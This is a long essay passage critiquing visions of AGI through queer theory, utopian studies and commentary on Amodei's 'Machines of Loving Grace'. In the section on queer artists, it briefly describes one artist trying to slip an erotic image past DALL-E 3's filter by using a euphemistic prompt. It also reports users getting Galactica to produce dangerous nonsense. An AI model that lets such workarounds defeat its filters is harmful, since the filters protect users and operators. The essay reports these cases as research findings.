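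One of Gebru and Torres's arguments doesn't depend on history. According to their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific job, but nobody can properly test an undefined one for safety. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, includes its call for well-scoped systems instead. One of Gebru and Torres's examples is Galactica, which Meta promoted as able to summarise papers, solve mathematics problems and more. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days. By then, users had got it to generate authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects such as the benefits of eating crushed glass.

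A laboratory can test a general model for a specific ability, such as helping a novice make a poison, so "cannot be tested" is too strong. But nobody can list every use in advance and certify the model for all of them. That is a good reason to want separate evidence before a hospital or a court relies on the model, and this reason doesn't depend on what Huxley wrote.

The demand in *Unsocial Intelligence* does not depend on eugenics either. When a company announces that a model has reached human level on a benchmark, readers need to know which humans took the test, how long they had, who marked the answers and which abilities the designers left out. A model that scores 80% beats students who average 60% but not specialists who average 90%. The company in the imaginary town could still announce that its system does most of the work, but it would have to add that it had counted only paid work.

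## What do queer theorists object to in these futures?

The company in the imaginary town didn't have to justify leaving unpaid care out of its count, because people usually measure work by wages. Queer theory studies how a measure, a kind of household or a way of life comes to seem so normal that nobody has to defend it. The field emerged around 1990 and took its name from an insult that activists had reclaimed. It began with sexuality, but *What's Queer About Queer Studies Now?* (Eng, Halberstam and Muñoz, 2005) places the field's political promise in a wider criticism that includes race, gender, class, nationality and religion.

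For example, many people expect a life to run in a certain order: school, work, marriage, children, retirement. Tax rules, house layouts and relatives' questions all reflect this expectation. It puts pressure on a gay man who never marries, and also on a widow who would like to share a house with a friend.

Norms of this kind can determine what people accept as fact. In *Queer Reflections on AI*, a 2024 essay collection, Klipphahn-Karge, Koster and Morais dos Santos Bruss retell a case from the artist Hito Steyerl. The consulting firm Booz Allen analysed the guests of a luxury hotel chain and found that many were young people from the Middle East and North Africa. The firm dismissed the finding as bad data until someone discovered that it was true.

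Queer theorists have published very little about AGI. The closest work concerns the size of current systems, the norms in their output, and the claim that their spread is inevitable. Lee Edelman and José Esteban Muñoz hold the field's two best-known views of the future, which oppose each other. Both published their views years before ChatGPT, and neither discussed AGI. Applying their arguments to AGI therefore requires inference, which a reader could dispute while accepting either argument.

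### Edelman and the Child

In 1997 President Clinton appeared with his wife and daughter in public service announcements for a group called the Coalition for America's Children. The announcements ended with the line "We're fighting for the children. Whose side are you on?" Edelman (2004) begins *No Future* with this slogan because nobody can take the other side. Such politics, which he calls reproductive futurism, justifies itself by appeal to the Child and so protects the existing order from people who want to live differently. Edelman warns readers not to confuse this symbolic Child with real children. He observes that even abortion rights campaigners say they are fighting for "our daughters and our sons".

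The Child is politically useful because it is not here yet, so anyone can speak for it without facing the inconvenient wishes that real citizens have. Governments can then limit the freedom of actual people to protect the Child's imaginary freedom. The reward for these sacrifices never arrives, since each generation of children grows up and has to make sacrifices for the next. Edelman cites the song from the musical *Annie* in which tomorrow is always a day away.

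To explain why this appeals to people, Edelman uses the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. On this account, people come to know themselves through a language that others made and that never quite fits them, so they feel incomplete. Politics promises to make them whole later. Society then treats queer people, whose sex does not lead to children, as a threat to that promise. Most gay activists reply that queer people are no threat. Edelman recommends that queer people accept the role of threat and refuse the future. He declines to say what he would put in its place, because any answer would be another promise. The critic Leo Bersani, praising Edelman's book, wrote that one could perhaps reproach Edelman only for not explaining how readers might survive agreeing with it.

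Brenkman, in *Queer Post-Politics*, accepts the criticism of the Child as an icon but doubts that psychoanalytic concepts can support a theory of politics. The criticism doesn't depend on those concepts, since readers need no view of the unconscious to check whether politicians use children to shut down an argument. Edelman's claim that all politics works this way is much harder to defend, because a union that strikes for shorter hours this year, for example, wants something for people alive now.

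Edelman's argument extends to promises of AGI in four steps:

1. A speaker names a beneficiary whom nobody can decently refuse, such as the billions of people who might live later.
2. These people are not here to say what they want, so the speaker says it for them.
3. People who are here have to give something up, such as a sea wall or a say over a data centre.
4. If AGI does not arrive on time, the speaker moves the date and the sacrifice continues.

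This objection fits Bostrom's arithmetic of future lives well, because those people exist only as a number, but it fits the promise of cures badly. Someone who has cancer today is a real person, not a symbol, and it would be cruel to refuse her a treatment as a protest against symbols.

The argument applies to warnings about AI as much as to promises. A campaigner who wants to halt AI for the sake of our grandchildren appeals to the Child, and so does a neighbour who opposes a data centre because of children's asthma. Edelman offers no way to choose between them. His argument also doesn't address the fear that AI will kill people alive now. When he insists that "the future stop here", he is rejecting a symbol, not expressing indifference to his readers' deaths. The argument also fits Kurzweil's singularity poorly, because reproductive futurism depends on heirs to inherit the existing order,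 whereas Kurzweil hopes people will live long enough not to need heirs.

### Muñoz and straight time

Muñoz (2009), in *Cruising Utopia*, calls Edelman's book "brilliant" but rejects its conclusion. He argues that giving up the future would leave queer people with only the present, which he calls a "prison house". He agrees that the usual future is a trap, but blames straight time, a linear sense of time in which the future only extends the present order. He describes straight time as a "dominant and overarching temporal and spatial organization of the world" (quoted in Public Seminar's *I was a spy in the house of gender normativity*, 2019). He writes that queerness is "not yet here", and proposes a future that people may never reach but can move towards together.

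Muñoz takes his idea of hope from the German Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch. Bloch distinguished abstract utopias, which have no connection to history and resemble ordinary optimism, from concrete ones, which express the hopes of a group in an actual struggle. Even a "solitary oddball" can have a concrete utopia if he dreams on behalf of many people. Such hopes often fail, but Muñoz thinks people should take the risk.

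Muñoz looks for signs of these futures in art and daily life, especially in New York around the 1960s. In Frank O'Hara's poem "Having a Coke with You", two men share a drink and secret smiles. Muñoz reads it as a glimpse of a world, not yet available to them, in which men could love each other openly. He also discusses the poet Eileen Myles, who earned money by looking after an older poet, James Schuyler, in his room at the Chelsea Hotel. The job was often awkward, but their talk and silences had a value beyond the wage. Muñoz thinks the past holds many possible futures that did not happen but that people could still take up.

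His quarrel with Edelman became known as the debate over the "antisocial thesis". According to *Beyond the Grave*, Robert Caserio coined the phrase as the title of a conference panel in 2005. Muñoz spoke there and described the antisocial position as "the gay white man's last stand" (quoted in *Queer Beyond Repair*). He meant that its defenders treat sexuality as separate from race and gender, which is easiest for people whose race and gender cause them no trouble. The label hides differences between the positions in the debate, of which Dean's *Afterword* distinguishes four. *An Interview with Lee Edelman* notes that Edelman himself has reservations about the label.

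Later critics strengthened Muñoz's case. *What Future?* argues that only a white child can serve as Edelman's symbolic Child. *Old Futures* objects that Edelman and many of his critics pay too little attention to mothers. If society has never promised some children a future, their parents are hardly conforming when they demand one. This is a serious problem for Edelman, whose argument assumes that everyone was promised the same future.

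Muñoz's argument also extends to the AGI story, again by inference. A scaling forecast extrapolates from past results. People who treat that forecast as the future may start to value the present as preparation, judging a power station or a university course by whether it brings AGI sooner or makes it safer. Muñoz would ask what else they assume will continue, such as who owns the machines and who looks after old people. Amodei's "eternal 1991" is easy to criticize on these grounds, since it names the future after a year in the past. Muñoz would then search the history of AI for abandoned possibilities and ask who still wants them.

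Awkwardly, that search also turns up neural networks, which were themselves an abandoned possibility, and Hinton looks a lot like the oddball who dreams for many. If his minority hope has become the industry's straight time, then the fact that an idea was once marginal is little evidence that it will set people free. Muñoz also needs his other condition, that the hope belongs to a group whose members share in its results.

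The concept of straight time fits only some of the predictions. Kurzweil extends past trends into the future, but Vinge defined the singularity as the point where present models stop working. A forecast that extends a trend may also be correct. Muñoz's objection is about how people use such a forecast, including which other plans they drop because of it.

### Aligned with what?

Sara Ahmed, a queer feminist theorist, starts from the "orientation" in sexual orientation. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* summarises her view that things look straight when they line up with dominant norms and queer when they fall out of line. Ahmed calls anything that keeps them in line, such as routine harassment, a "straightening device". People who fall out of line feel disoriented, which is uncomfortable but can reveal a norm they had been following without noticing. Ahmed also writes about "queer use", when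 a thing is used in a way its designers did not intend or by people they did not intend it for. Her example is a postbox in which birds have nested.

AI researchers also speak of aligning a system with its makers' goals. The shared word proves nothing by itself, but an engineer can fully align a model in this sense and still have it hold millions of people to one company's idea of decency. Ahmed's work raises the question of whose line the model follows. Again by inference, the question would matter more for AGI, because if one system did most intellectual work, people who disliked its defaults would have few alternatives.

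*Un-Straightening Generative AI* studied how artists deal with such defaults by giving 13 queer artists in the United States five weeks of access to OpenAI's GPT-4 for text and DALL-E 3 for images. The artists met in weekly online workshops, and most of them began with slides the artists had made about their experiences. The researchers logged 142 conversations with GPT-4 and 2,092 image requests, 401 of which DALL-E 3 refused.

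The artists ran into norms about more than sex. DALL-E 3 refused a request for "police" but accepted "police officer". A Native American artist could not get it to imitate the asymmetrical pottery of Juan Quezada, because it kept filling empty space with repeated patterns. Another artist asked for a tornado and got butterflies as well. Requests for "a queer person" mostly produced young, thin people covered in rainbows. Some workarounds were good examples of queer use. One artist tried to get an erotic image past the filter by asking for "two loaves of bread" in the style of Tom of Finland, who drew homoerotic cartoons.

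One artist asked DALL-E 3 for "intimacy" 24 times. It refused five times, and none of the 19 pictures it produced showed a same-sex couple. If 5% of its pictures of intimacy showed such couples, a set of 19 would include none 38% of the time. At 15%, that would happen less than 5% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that same-sex couples were uncommon, but not that the model never drew them. The refusals are harder to interpret, because many of the artists were trying to break the models and often repeated a rejected request. The researchers found that the word "female" was associated with refusal and "male" with acceptance, but they rightly say that their analysis is not a full audit.

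The same artists found the models useful for cover letters, computer code and emails to clients. The conventional style that had frustrated them in other work was helpful in a cover letter.

OpenAI could fix the "intimacy" problem by making same-sex couples more common in the images, but Klipphahn-Karge and colleagues draw on Edelman to ask whether inclusion in a system built around heterosexual norms could ever satisfy queer people. The answer surely depends on the system. Better pictures of gay couples do little harm, but a face-recognition system that works better on a minority also makes its members easier for police to find. Xenofeminists, who want to turn technology to feminist ends, would be more hopeful.

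### Artists who refuse

Some artists want no part in these systems. For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 queer artists in the United States through Reddit and Twitter and interviewed each for about an hour between March and May 2024. Those who gave their age were between 20 and 33, ten were trans, non-binary or otherwise gender non-conforming, and only one made a living mainly from art. Nine disliked generative AI, four were neutral and two liked it. Eight of the 15 had never used it.

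Many of the artists valued art for the ties it creates. One crocheted presents for his male friends, in a country where, he said, men do not learn to show affection. Another gave friends pottery to remind them that they were loved. They thought that generative AI broke such ties, because companies trained models on art without asking, and employers used the models to spend less on artists. Some saw the problem differently, including one who said that nobody would fear replacement if artists did not have to make a living from their art.

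The artist who supplied the paper's title feared that Microsoft might use pictures from a forgotten blog, and had stopped putting work online. Other artists avoided the models out of solidarity or approved of exposing AI images that people passed off as their own. Exposing these images also led to false accusations against some artists who had used no AI, and they began filming themselves at work as proof. A few artists saw promise in the strangeness of early image models, and one missed the days when "you could see a machine struggling to comprehend stuff".

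Taylor and colleagues describe these refusals as resistance to straight time, because popular accounts present generative AI as inevitable and the artists act as if it were not. They come closer than any other published work to applying Muñoz to a story about AI's future, though they discuss current tools and not AGI. Their argument is more convincing against the claim that everyone will use AI, which enough refusals would prove false, than against the claim that someone will build more capable machines. An artist who keeps her drawings offline does almost nothing to prevent that.

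Small studies like these can uncover reasons and side effects that a survey might miss, such as the burden of proving that a drawing is your own, but they cannot show how many queer artists feel this way. The participants were volunteers, and the two research teams, both at Carnegie Mellon University, shared most of their members. Taylor and colleagues cite a larger survey in which trans, non-binary and disabled Americans were more negative about AI than members of dominant groups, which supports the general direction of these findings. Neither study had a comparison group of straight artists, so neither can show that the participants objected because they were queer. Both studies concerned the AI of 2024, so complaints about symmetrical pictures may be out of date, but the complaint about consent does not depend on how good the pictures are.

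### Dhaliwal on the size of models

*A few notes on the scalar foundations of foundation models* (Dhaliwal, 2026) makes the most direct link between queerness and scale. Foundation models are large general-purpose models such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. Dhaliwal, a professor of digital humanities at the University of Basel, presented an earlier version at a Berlin event on "queering AI", but the essay does not cite Edelman, Muñoz or Ahmed and draws more on historians of science and critics of scale such as Tsing. It mentions AGI only in passing, as something a technologist might hope for.

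Dhaliwal begins by observing that people usually make a tool for a job they already have, whereas companies build foundation models first and then invite everyone to find uses for them. This turns the public into unpaid testers and postpones the question of what the models are for. Dhaliwal compares the models to archives, which keep documents for questions that nobody has asked yet.

The comparison is less critical of the companies than it first looks. Archivists aren't considered frauds for not knowing what historians will want, and Dhaliwal accepts that putting off a purpose is not always bad. Dhaliwal objects to the social relations that ChatGPT creates. One difference is that an archive can wait a century for the right reader, while a company has to earn back its spending and so has a reason to press uses on people. Muñoz's horizon is also open-ended, but he wanted a group to decide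 together what to do with it.

The essay then explains the industry's faith in size as a habit formed by two surprises. The first was the success of neural networks, which had earlier lost out to programs that followed hand-written rules. People blamed the earlier failure on a shortage of data and computing power. The second was ChatGPT, since most experts in 2008 did not expect that training on the whole internet could produce such a system. Dhaliwal argues that companies now treat every disappointment as a reason to scale further. The money comes from investors who, since the 1970s, have had more capital than profitable places to put it. They have made wilder and wilder bets, and ChatGPT succeeded after many others failed.

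This is a good warning, because a company that treats both success and failure as reasons to continue cannot learn from either. But the companies have not behaved quite like that. Much of OpenAI's progress after GPT-4 came from a change of method, to reinforcement learning. Dhaliwal also says evidence against scaling is growing, and cites the 2020 paper by Kaplan's team among studies with signs that larger models cost too much and can perform worse. The paper found diminishing returns, which supports the point about cost, but it also found that larger models kept improving. OpenAI's loss has fallen faster since early 2026, so the evidence against Dhaliwal is now stronger.

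Dhaliwal proposes treating the models as objects of wonder and studying what surprises us about them. For example, when several of Dhaliwal's students asked ChatGPT for the running time of *Blade Runner*, it advised them to contact a suicide helpline. Dhaliwal also proposes that nothing we need from AI requires a foundation model. That is plausible for sorting a library's photographs, but the models that now produce new mathematics came from companies with enormous amounts of compute. Dhaliwal adds that most of AI's environmental impact comes from training. That may be true of a model that few people use, but it is doubtful for a service that answers hundreds of millions of people.

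The essay ends with proposals that Dhaliwal calls "scalar queerings" and admits are "undercooked". People could stop expecting computers to serve them. On this view, people fear that AI will replace them because companies design it to do a person's job, and artists might find more interesting things to do with it. People could also make the models smaller. Communities would build their own, run them on local machines and decide for themselves what counts as efficient. These models might be good at one thing and bad at most others. A village could train one on recordings of its dialect, for example.

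These proposals describe another way to live with AI, and they would be worth trying whatever happens with AGI. They would not stop anyone else from building it. Dhaliwal sees "no reason why we must participate in those bets", but people who don't bet on AGI would still have to live with the results if someone else built it.

### When "queer" means "unusual"

It is not obvious why Dhaliwal's village model is queer rather than just odd. Wiegman recalls in *Why Can't Homosexuals be Extraordinary?* that Bersani had this worry in the 1990s, when he asked whether "queer" had come to describe political rather than erotic tendencies. If the word covers any departure from a norm, it includes a billionaire who plans to live forever and may exclude a gay couple who live conventionally.

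*Un-Straightening Generative AI* concedes that not all queer people are unconventional, and distinguishes research that uses queer theory from research about LGBTQ people. Taylor and colleagues add that queer art, in Muñoz's sense, resists capitalism and other forms of oppression, so the AI images Altman shares are not queer art just because he is gay. This definition weakens one of their findings, that queer art resists capitalism, because it already requires queer art to do so.

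A reader can test whether a claim depends on the word "queer" by replacing it with "unusual". The result about "intimacy" loses most of its point, since the couples missing from the pictures were of a particular kind, and governments and publishers have long kept them out of sight. Dhaliwal's argument for small models loses very little, because it is an argument for variety and local control.

### Small models have norms too

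A small model can be just as conventional as a large one. Dhaliwal recommends pretrained small models, which carry the choices of whoever trained them. A small model trained on the same web pages as a large one will pick up the same stereotypes, and because it has less capacity, it may keep the most common patterns and lose the rare ones. Communities can also be stricter than companies. A congregation could train a model that is local, odd and specialized but never mentions gay couples.

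Small size does make control cheaper. People who run a model on their own computer can retrain it, remove its filters and keep it for as long as they like. Several artists in the workshops preferred the distorted pictures of older image models, but OpenAI had closed its public interface to DALL-E 2, saying that DALL-E 3 made better images. Anyone with enough hardware can also alter a large model whose maker has released it, but a fan-fiction group can afford to run a small one.

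Permission is also easier to get for a small collection, because a group can ask its forty members, while no company can consult everyone who has ever posted a drawing online. Taylor and colleagues suggest building surreal image models from small collections that artists have agreed to share. That would resolve the complaint about consent, whatever norms the model ended up with.

Researchers could separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of artists' control over it by giving the same artists a small local model and a large one, with the same filter settings, and prompting each model for "intimacy" 200 times. If the small model produced more same-sex couples than the large one only after the artists retrained it, the retraining would explain the improvement.

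## Is the singularity a utopia?

Writers in utopian studies object that in most visions of AGI, the machines change beyond recognition while ownership, work and government stay much as they are. They mostly don't mind that the visions are utopian, but they look for a change in who controls the technology and seldom find one. An artist who retrains a small model makes a change of this kind, because retraining changes who controls the model as well as what it draws.

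Thomas More coined the word "utopia" in 1516 as a pun on "good place" and "no place". In everyday English it now suggests an unrealistic scheme, or one that somebody would have to impose by force. In *Where there is no vision, the people perish*, the sociologist Ruth Levitas (2017) counts any expression of the desire for a better way of living as utopian, whether a song, a prayer or a party programme. A "social utopia", more specifically, describes a whole society and how its work, government and beliefs fit together.

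Kurzweil's singularity is a utopia in the broad sense, but few versions of the singularity are social utopias. Vinge's cannot be, because nobody can describe institutions that lie beyond what we can foresee. Marx refused to describe communism for a similar reason. Levitas explains that Marx thought society forms people, so nobody can predict what the people of a different society will need. Marxists therefore have weak grounds for complaining that a vision of the future is vague. They have a better case against writers who describe the medicine of the future in detail but hardly mention its property law.

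### Wishes that come true

In *Something's Missing* (1964), the German philosophers Ernst Bloch, from whom Muñoz took his idea of hope, and Theodor Adorno discuss why utopia had lost its appeal in an age of inventions. Adorno lists television, supersonic flight and the possibility of space travel as old dreams that engineers had fulfilled without making anyone happy. People had longed to see distant things, he says, but television showed them a singer rhyming about roses and moonlight. He compares these fulfilled dreams to the fairy tale of a farmer who wishes a sausage onto his wife's nose and has to use his next wish to remove it.

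Bloch only partly agreed. He said technology had fulfilled a small selection of human wishes, and he counted anaesthesia as a real achievement. Adorno then corrected himself, attributing the disappointment to the contrast between individual inventions and a society that stayed the same as a whole, rather than to technology itself. He understood utopia as a change to the whole of society, which he thought people had lost the ability to imagine.

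Adorno also claimed that everyone knows deep down that people could live free and without hunger, and that those who dismiss the idea have sided with whatever prevents it. No evidence could count against this, because he treats any denial as a sign of having taken that side. His more modest point, that what an invention does for people depends on the social arrangements around it, is easier to defend. But his pessimism fits television better than medicine, since a vaccine that saves a child from malaria has done most of its good even if society does not change.

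### Abstract and concrete utopias

Bloch bases his distinction between abstract and concrete utopias on two kinds of possibility. In *The Principle of Hope*, he says some things are possible only in the sense that present knowledge cannot rule them out. Others are "really possible" because some of their conditions already exist and others are still developing. Abstract utopias skip over those conditions, while concrete ones start from them. In *Marxism, Romanticism and Utopia*, Levitas adds that abstract utopias mainly compensate people for the life they have, and that most actual dreams mix the two kinds.

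For example, a cleaner who imagines winning the lottery is consoling herself. If she and her colleagues imagine a shorter working week, and they have a union and are hard to replace, their dream is closer to a concrete utopia.

In Bloch's terms, a forecast of AGI can be concrete about the technology but abstract about society. Many of the technical conditions for AGI exist and others are developing, so cheap machine intelligence is a real possibility in his sense, and a critic who dismisses it as fantasy is not following him. Giving everyone a fair share of the benefits depends on other conditions, such as laws and organisations strong enough to secure that share, and building a larger model does not create them.

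Levitas objects that Bloch gives no criteria for telling concrete utopias from abstract ones. This matters because the label "concrete" is only as reliable as the evidence about conditions, and Bloch misjudged the conditions in the country where he lived. He settled in East Germany in 1949, believed that utopia was emerging there and in the Soviet Union, and left for the West in 1961, when the Berlin Wall went up.

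Bloch's attack on automatic optimism has held up better. Some Marxists had expected capitalism to collapse without their help. Bloch called such faith in progress "new opium for the people", because people who think the future is already settled have no reason to act. He recommended "militant optimism", which meant treating the outcome as open and working to decide it. He also wanted Marxism to combine a "cold stream", the analysis of what conditions allow, with a "warm stream", the hope that gives the analysis its purpose.

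### A method for reading utopias

Levitas does not try to sort good utopias from bad ones in advance. She treats a utopia as a hypothesis about how people might live, which others should then criticise, and she expects every utopia to fail in some respect. Her method has three modes:

- The archaeological mode digs out the picture of a good society that a policy or a speech takes for granted.
- The ontological mode asks what people are like in that picture and what is supposed to make them happy.
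- The architectural mode designs the institutions of an alternative, again as a hypothesis.

The archaeological mode is useful for texts whose authors would never call them utopian. Velcro City's *The Imaginary Reconstitution of Society*, a blogger's notes on Levitas's 2013 book *Utopia as Method*, repeats her example of public talk about growth and meritocracy, which implies a society that is neither sustainable nor equal. The blogger adds that critics tend not to raise the usual objections to utopia against blueprints from governments and businesses, because those blueprints look achievable.

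Amodei's essay on the benefits of AI, *Machines of Loving Grace*, is a fair test for the method. He offers his predictions as a "starting prompt" for people who know more than he does, and argues that a concrete vision advances discussion more than a heavily hedged one. This is close to what Levitas means by a hypothesis.

### What society does Amodei assume?

In the essay, Amodei supposes that companies will soon have AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would have an owner rather than citizens and a government, and he says almost nothing about who the owner would be or on what terms everyone else could use it. He expects its discoveries to reach people through markets, which he thinks are good at bringing prices down, and through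 philanthropy and public programmes.

Abroad, Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to secure the supply of chips, keep them from adversaries and build a decisive military lead. The coalition would then offer the benefits of AI to other countries in return for their support. He compares this to "Atoms for Peace", the programme that Jasanoff and Kim used to illustrate a government's imaginary.

This bargain conflicts with his closing argument that children should not die of preventable diseases and that everyone's children have an equal right not to. If a dictator refuses the coalition's terms, the children in that country still have the same claim to a new vaccine as any others, but Amodei does not say whether the coalition would send it. He could resolve the conflict by excluding medicine from the bargain. An archaeological reading is useful here because it replaces a general suspicion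 about power with a question he could answer.

Amodei also feels that many attempts to imagine a good world would "inevitably lead roughly here". Past attempts differed widely. The islanders in Thomas More's *Utopia* kept slaves, the Italian friar Tommaso Campanella designed a strictly ordered city, and the English socialist William Morris imagined a future without schools. People today may agree more than these writers did, but Amodei grants that his vision embodies political choices that some readers will reject.

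### What people does he assume?

Amodei's essay doesn't fit the common criticism that technologists picture people as isolated and selfish. He thinks that meaning comes mostly from relationships, not paid work, and he mentions his own pleasure in swimming, video games and talking to friends. He sees no reason why better machines should make human effort pointless, since people can enjoy cycling up a mountain without being the best in the world at it.

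Socialists argued about a similar question in the nineteenth century. Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* described a centralised economy that kept labour to a minimum. Morris replied in 1890 with *News from Nowhere*, in which people enjoy their work and the Houses of Parliament are used to store manure. In his review of Bellamy, which Levitas quotes, Morris wanted to reduce the pain of labour more than its amount, and warned that people cannot "shuffle off the business of life" on to the state. Amodei is closer to Bellamy. He hopes that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might help poor countries grow by 10% a year, although he also says that governments should not hand economic policy to an AI planner. Morris would have asked what the citizens of those countries would still decide for themselves.

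Amodei is less generous about refusal. He worries about an "opt-out problem", in which the people least able to make good decisions reject the technologies that would improve their decisions, and could end up as a "dystopian underclass". He rules out coercion and hopes that a better understanding of science, perhaps with AI's help, will change their minds. That may be right for someone who refuses a safe vaccine because of a rumour. But it doesn't apply to the artists who kept their drawings offline, who understood the technology well enough and objected to companies using other people's art without asking.

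### Which institutions does he leave out?

Amodei's discussion of biology contains both of Bloch's streams, because it covers his hopes for cures as well as the limits that slow experiments. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from major discoveries, such as gene editing, that occur about once a year. He also gives some detail about politics, suggesting that AI could help citizens claim all the benefits they are legally entitled to, check courts and police for rights violations, and help people who disagree find common ground.

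Amodei analyzes the economy far less. He expects people to stay employed for a while, doing whatever machines still do badly or expensively. In the long run, he thinks "our current economic setup will no longer make sense". His suggestions for a replacement include a universal basic income, an economy of AI systems that hand out resources to people, and "Whuffie points", a reputation-based currency from science fiction. He admits that nobody has yet done a good job of imagining what will be needed.

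Two sections of Amodei's essay each leave inequality of wealth to the other. In the third section, he calls it a harder problem than access to medicine and promises to discuss it in the fifth. In the fifth, he sets inequality aside as a separate problem, which he says he discussed in the third.

A simple example shows why the omission matters. On an imaginary island, 100 workers earn $40,000 each and five owners share profits of $1 million. AI raises the island's output tenfold, from $5 million to $50 million, but cuts total wages to $2 million. Average income rises tenfold, but each worker's pay halves to $20,000, while each owner receives $9.6 million. If the island taxed profits at 20% and divided the money equally among all 105 people, each person would get about $91,000, and a worker's income would rise to about $111,000, nearly three times what it was before AI.

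The example supports Amodei's belief that a much larger economy could make everyone better off at little cost to the owners. But the workers' security would depend on a tax that provides more than four-fifths of their income. Five very rich people have a reason to oppose that tax, and the workers can no longer put much pressure on them by striking.

Amodei's essay only partly fits the charge that AI visions leave society as it is. He expects work to change completely. He wants existing democracies to become fairer and to spread, which would change who rules but not the form of government. The critics are right about ownership, which the essay leaves unchanged.

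### Billionaires and the Culture

Technology executives often cite the novelist Iain M. Banks when they describe life after AGI. Banks, a socialist who disliked the super-rich, set a series of books in the Culture, a spacefaring society without money or scarcity in which superintelligent "Minds" run nearly everything. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collects the executives' tributes. Elon Musk has called himself a "utopian anarchist" of Banks's kind, Mark Zuckerberg recommended *The Player of Games*, and Hassabis described the series as "the best picture of a post-AGI future".

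Boucher and McAvan, who work in literary studies, think these readers miss the irony. Banks described the humans of the Culture as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". The Culture also has a secret service, Special Circumstances, which uses manipulation and sabotage to defend a society that disapproves of both. Boucher and McAvan compare this to the "state of exception", the German jurist Carl Schmitt's idea that a sovereign can suspend the law in an emergency. They argue that the novels, when read without irony, give AI's promoters a way to justify disruption and authoritarian politics for the sake of future abundance.

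Someone's favourite books are weak evidence of why they build a data centre, and Boucher and McAvan accept that the fiction does not determine what its readers do. Accepting a sacrifice now for a benefit later is also too common to prove much; building railways required it too. The comparison with Schmitt needs cases in which a company broke a rule it would normally accept and justified doing so by pointing to the future. Training models on artists' work without permission might be one, if executives justified it that way.

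Amodei also draws on *The Player of Games*, in which a visitor from the Culture defeats an emperor at the complicated game by which a cruel empire chooses its rulers. He takes this to show that cooperative values can win even in a hostile society. Boucher and McAvan add details that he omits: the Minds tricked the player into taking part, and the emperor dies when a disguised drone reflects a shot back at him. The plot is fiction, so it isn't evidence about values either way. But as an analogy it is less comforting than Amodei suggests, because the cooperative side also had much stronger machines and lied to the human who represented it.

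The Culture has no shareholders, and nobody owns a Mind. An executive who presents the Culture as the goal should be able to explain how the present owners of AI would come to give up their ownership.

### Jameson's singularity

In Marxist criticism, "singularity" also has a meaning unrelated to machine intelligence. The American critic Fredric Jameson uses it for things that are one of a kind and belong to no general category. In *The Aesthetics of Singularity* (2015), he argues that such things have become typical of culture since about 1980, as capitalism became global and people's sense of time shrank to the present. For example, he says action films have become strings of explosions with plot as filler, so watching the trailer is often enough. Another example is Damien Hirst's dead shark, which combines an animal, an aquarium and a philosophical title. It is neither a painting nor a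 sculpture in the old sense, and it has no style that a later artist could develop.

Jameson's economic model for this is the financial derivative, a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an exchange rate. A bank can write one to cover the particular mix of currencies and risks in a single deal, and the next deal will need a different one. The contract also turns an uncertain future into a price someone can pay today.

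Extending this to AGI is an inference, and it only partly holds. An investor who values a company by its chance of reaching AGI also puts a price today on a single future event, without needing to imagine how anyone will live afterwards. But Jameson thought that belief in modernisation and progress was "definitively over", whereas Altman's account of progress from the Stone Age to the Intelligence Age is as confident as any Victorian one, and investors have backed it with enormous sums.

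### Boomers and doomers

Jameson's influence is clearer in *Populism, or, The Cultural Logic of Late Fascism* (September 2026), an essay by the art historian T. J. Demos. Demos describes a "boomer-doomer dialectic", in which some people promise that AI will bring abundance, others warn that it will kill everyone, and the argument between them crowds out other political questions. His main example is *Literally No Place* (2023), an eighteen-minute video by Daniel Felstead and Jenn Leung whose title translates half of More's pun. The artists stage the positions of Altman, Yudkowsky and Bostrom and alter the men's voices to sound feminine and queer, which makes familiar speeches strange and funny. The video ends with a barrage of viral images cut to fast dance music.

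Felstead and Leung conclude that both sides of the debate express the same old greed and colonial ideology. Demos thinks this critique doesn't go far enough, because it exposes the greed and ideology without asking who will own the platforms. To answer that question, Demos recommends what Jameson called "cognitive mapping", which means working out one's place in a social system too large for anyone to see whole.

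Demos is inconsistent about the danger, however. The essay lists superintelligence among the "hallucinated villains" of right-wing politics, but later describes the split between optimists and pessimists as one that may decide humanity's fate. Which view is right affects how much ownership can solve. Who owns the platforms may well be the main question if superintelligence is a fantasy, but if people could lose control of such a system, a workers' cooperative that built one would be in as much danger as a company.

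### In defence of technological utopias

The philosopher Martin Sand, at Delft University of Technology, defends technological utopias as tools for thinking about justice. In *Technological Utopianism and the Idea of Justice*, Sand (2024) points out that theories of justice usually assume that goods are scarce and that people die, have limited concern for strangers, have limited knowledge, and reasonably disagree. A story in which technology makes one of these assumptions false shows how much a theory depends on it. Sand does not ask readers to believe these stories as predictions, and he thinks some are a waste of time.

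Death is a good test because utopian Marxists disagree about it. In the 1964 conversation, Adorno called abolishing death the heart of the matter and suspected that people who found the idea horrible had accepted the world as it is. He did not have a scientific discovery in mind, however. Jameson took nearly the opposite view. New Left Review's *Singularity*, an obituary of him, quotes his argument that utopia would solve the problem of death by making each person's death "a matter of limited concern". A critic who mocks Kurzweil for wanting to live forever is therefore siding with Jameson against Adorno and needs to explain why.

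Sand's approach gives a more practical reason to think about immortality, even if nobody ever becomes immortal. Many countries tax fortunes when their owners die. Suppose a fortune grows by 3% a year and the state takes 40% at each death, about every 30 years. After 90 years and three deaths, the heirs have 3.1 times the original sum. An owner who never died would have 14.3 times the original sum. Because the tax applies only when owners die, anyone who relies on it to keep wealth from piling up would need a different tax in a world of very long lives.

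Even on its own terms, the defence is limited. Readers can learn about justice from a technological utopia only if its author or a critic asks what would happen to taxes, families and courts. If everyone discusses only the cure for ageing, the utopia's assumptions stay hidden.

### Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) discusses some of these questions at length. It assumes the outcome Bostrom hoped for in *Superintelligence*, in which people have developed superintelligence safely and govern it well. Boucher and McAvan summarise the result as a society in which people mostly play and look for the meaning of life. Their summary is accurate but makes the problem sound easier than Bostrom finds it.

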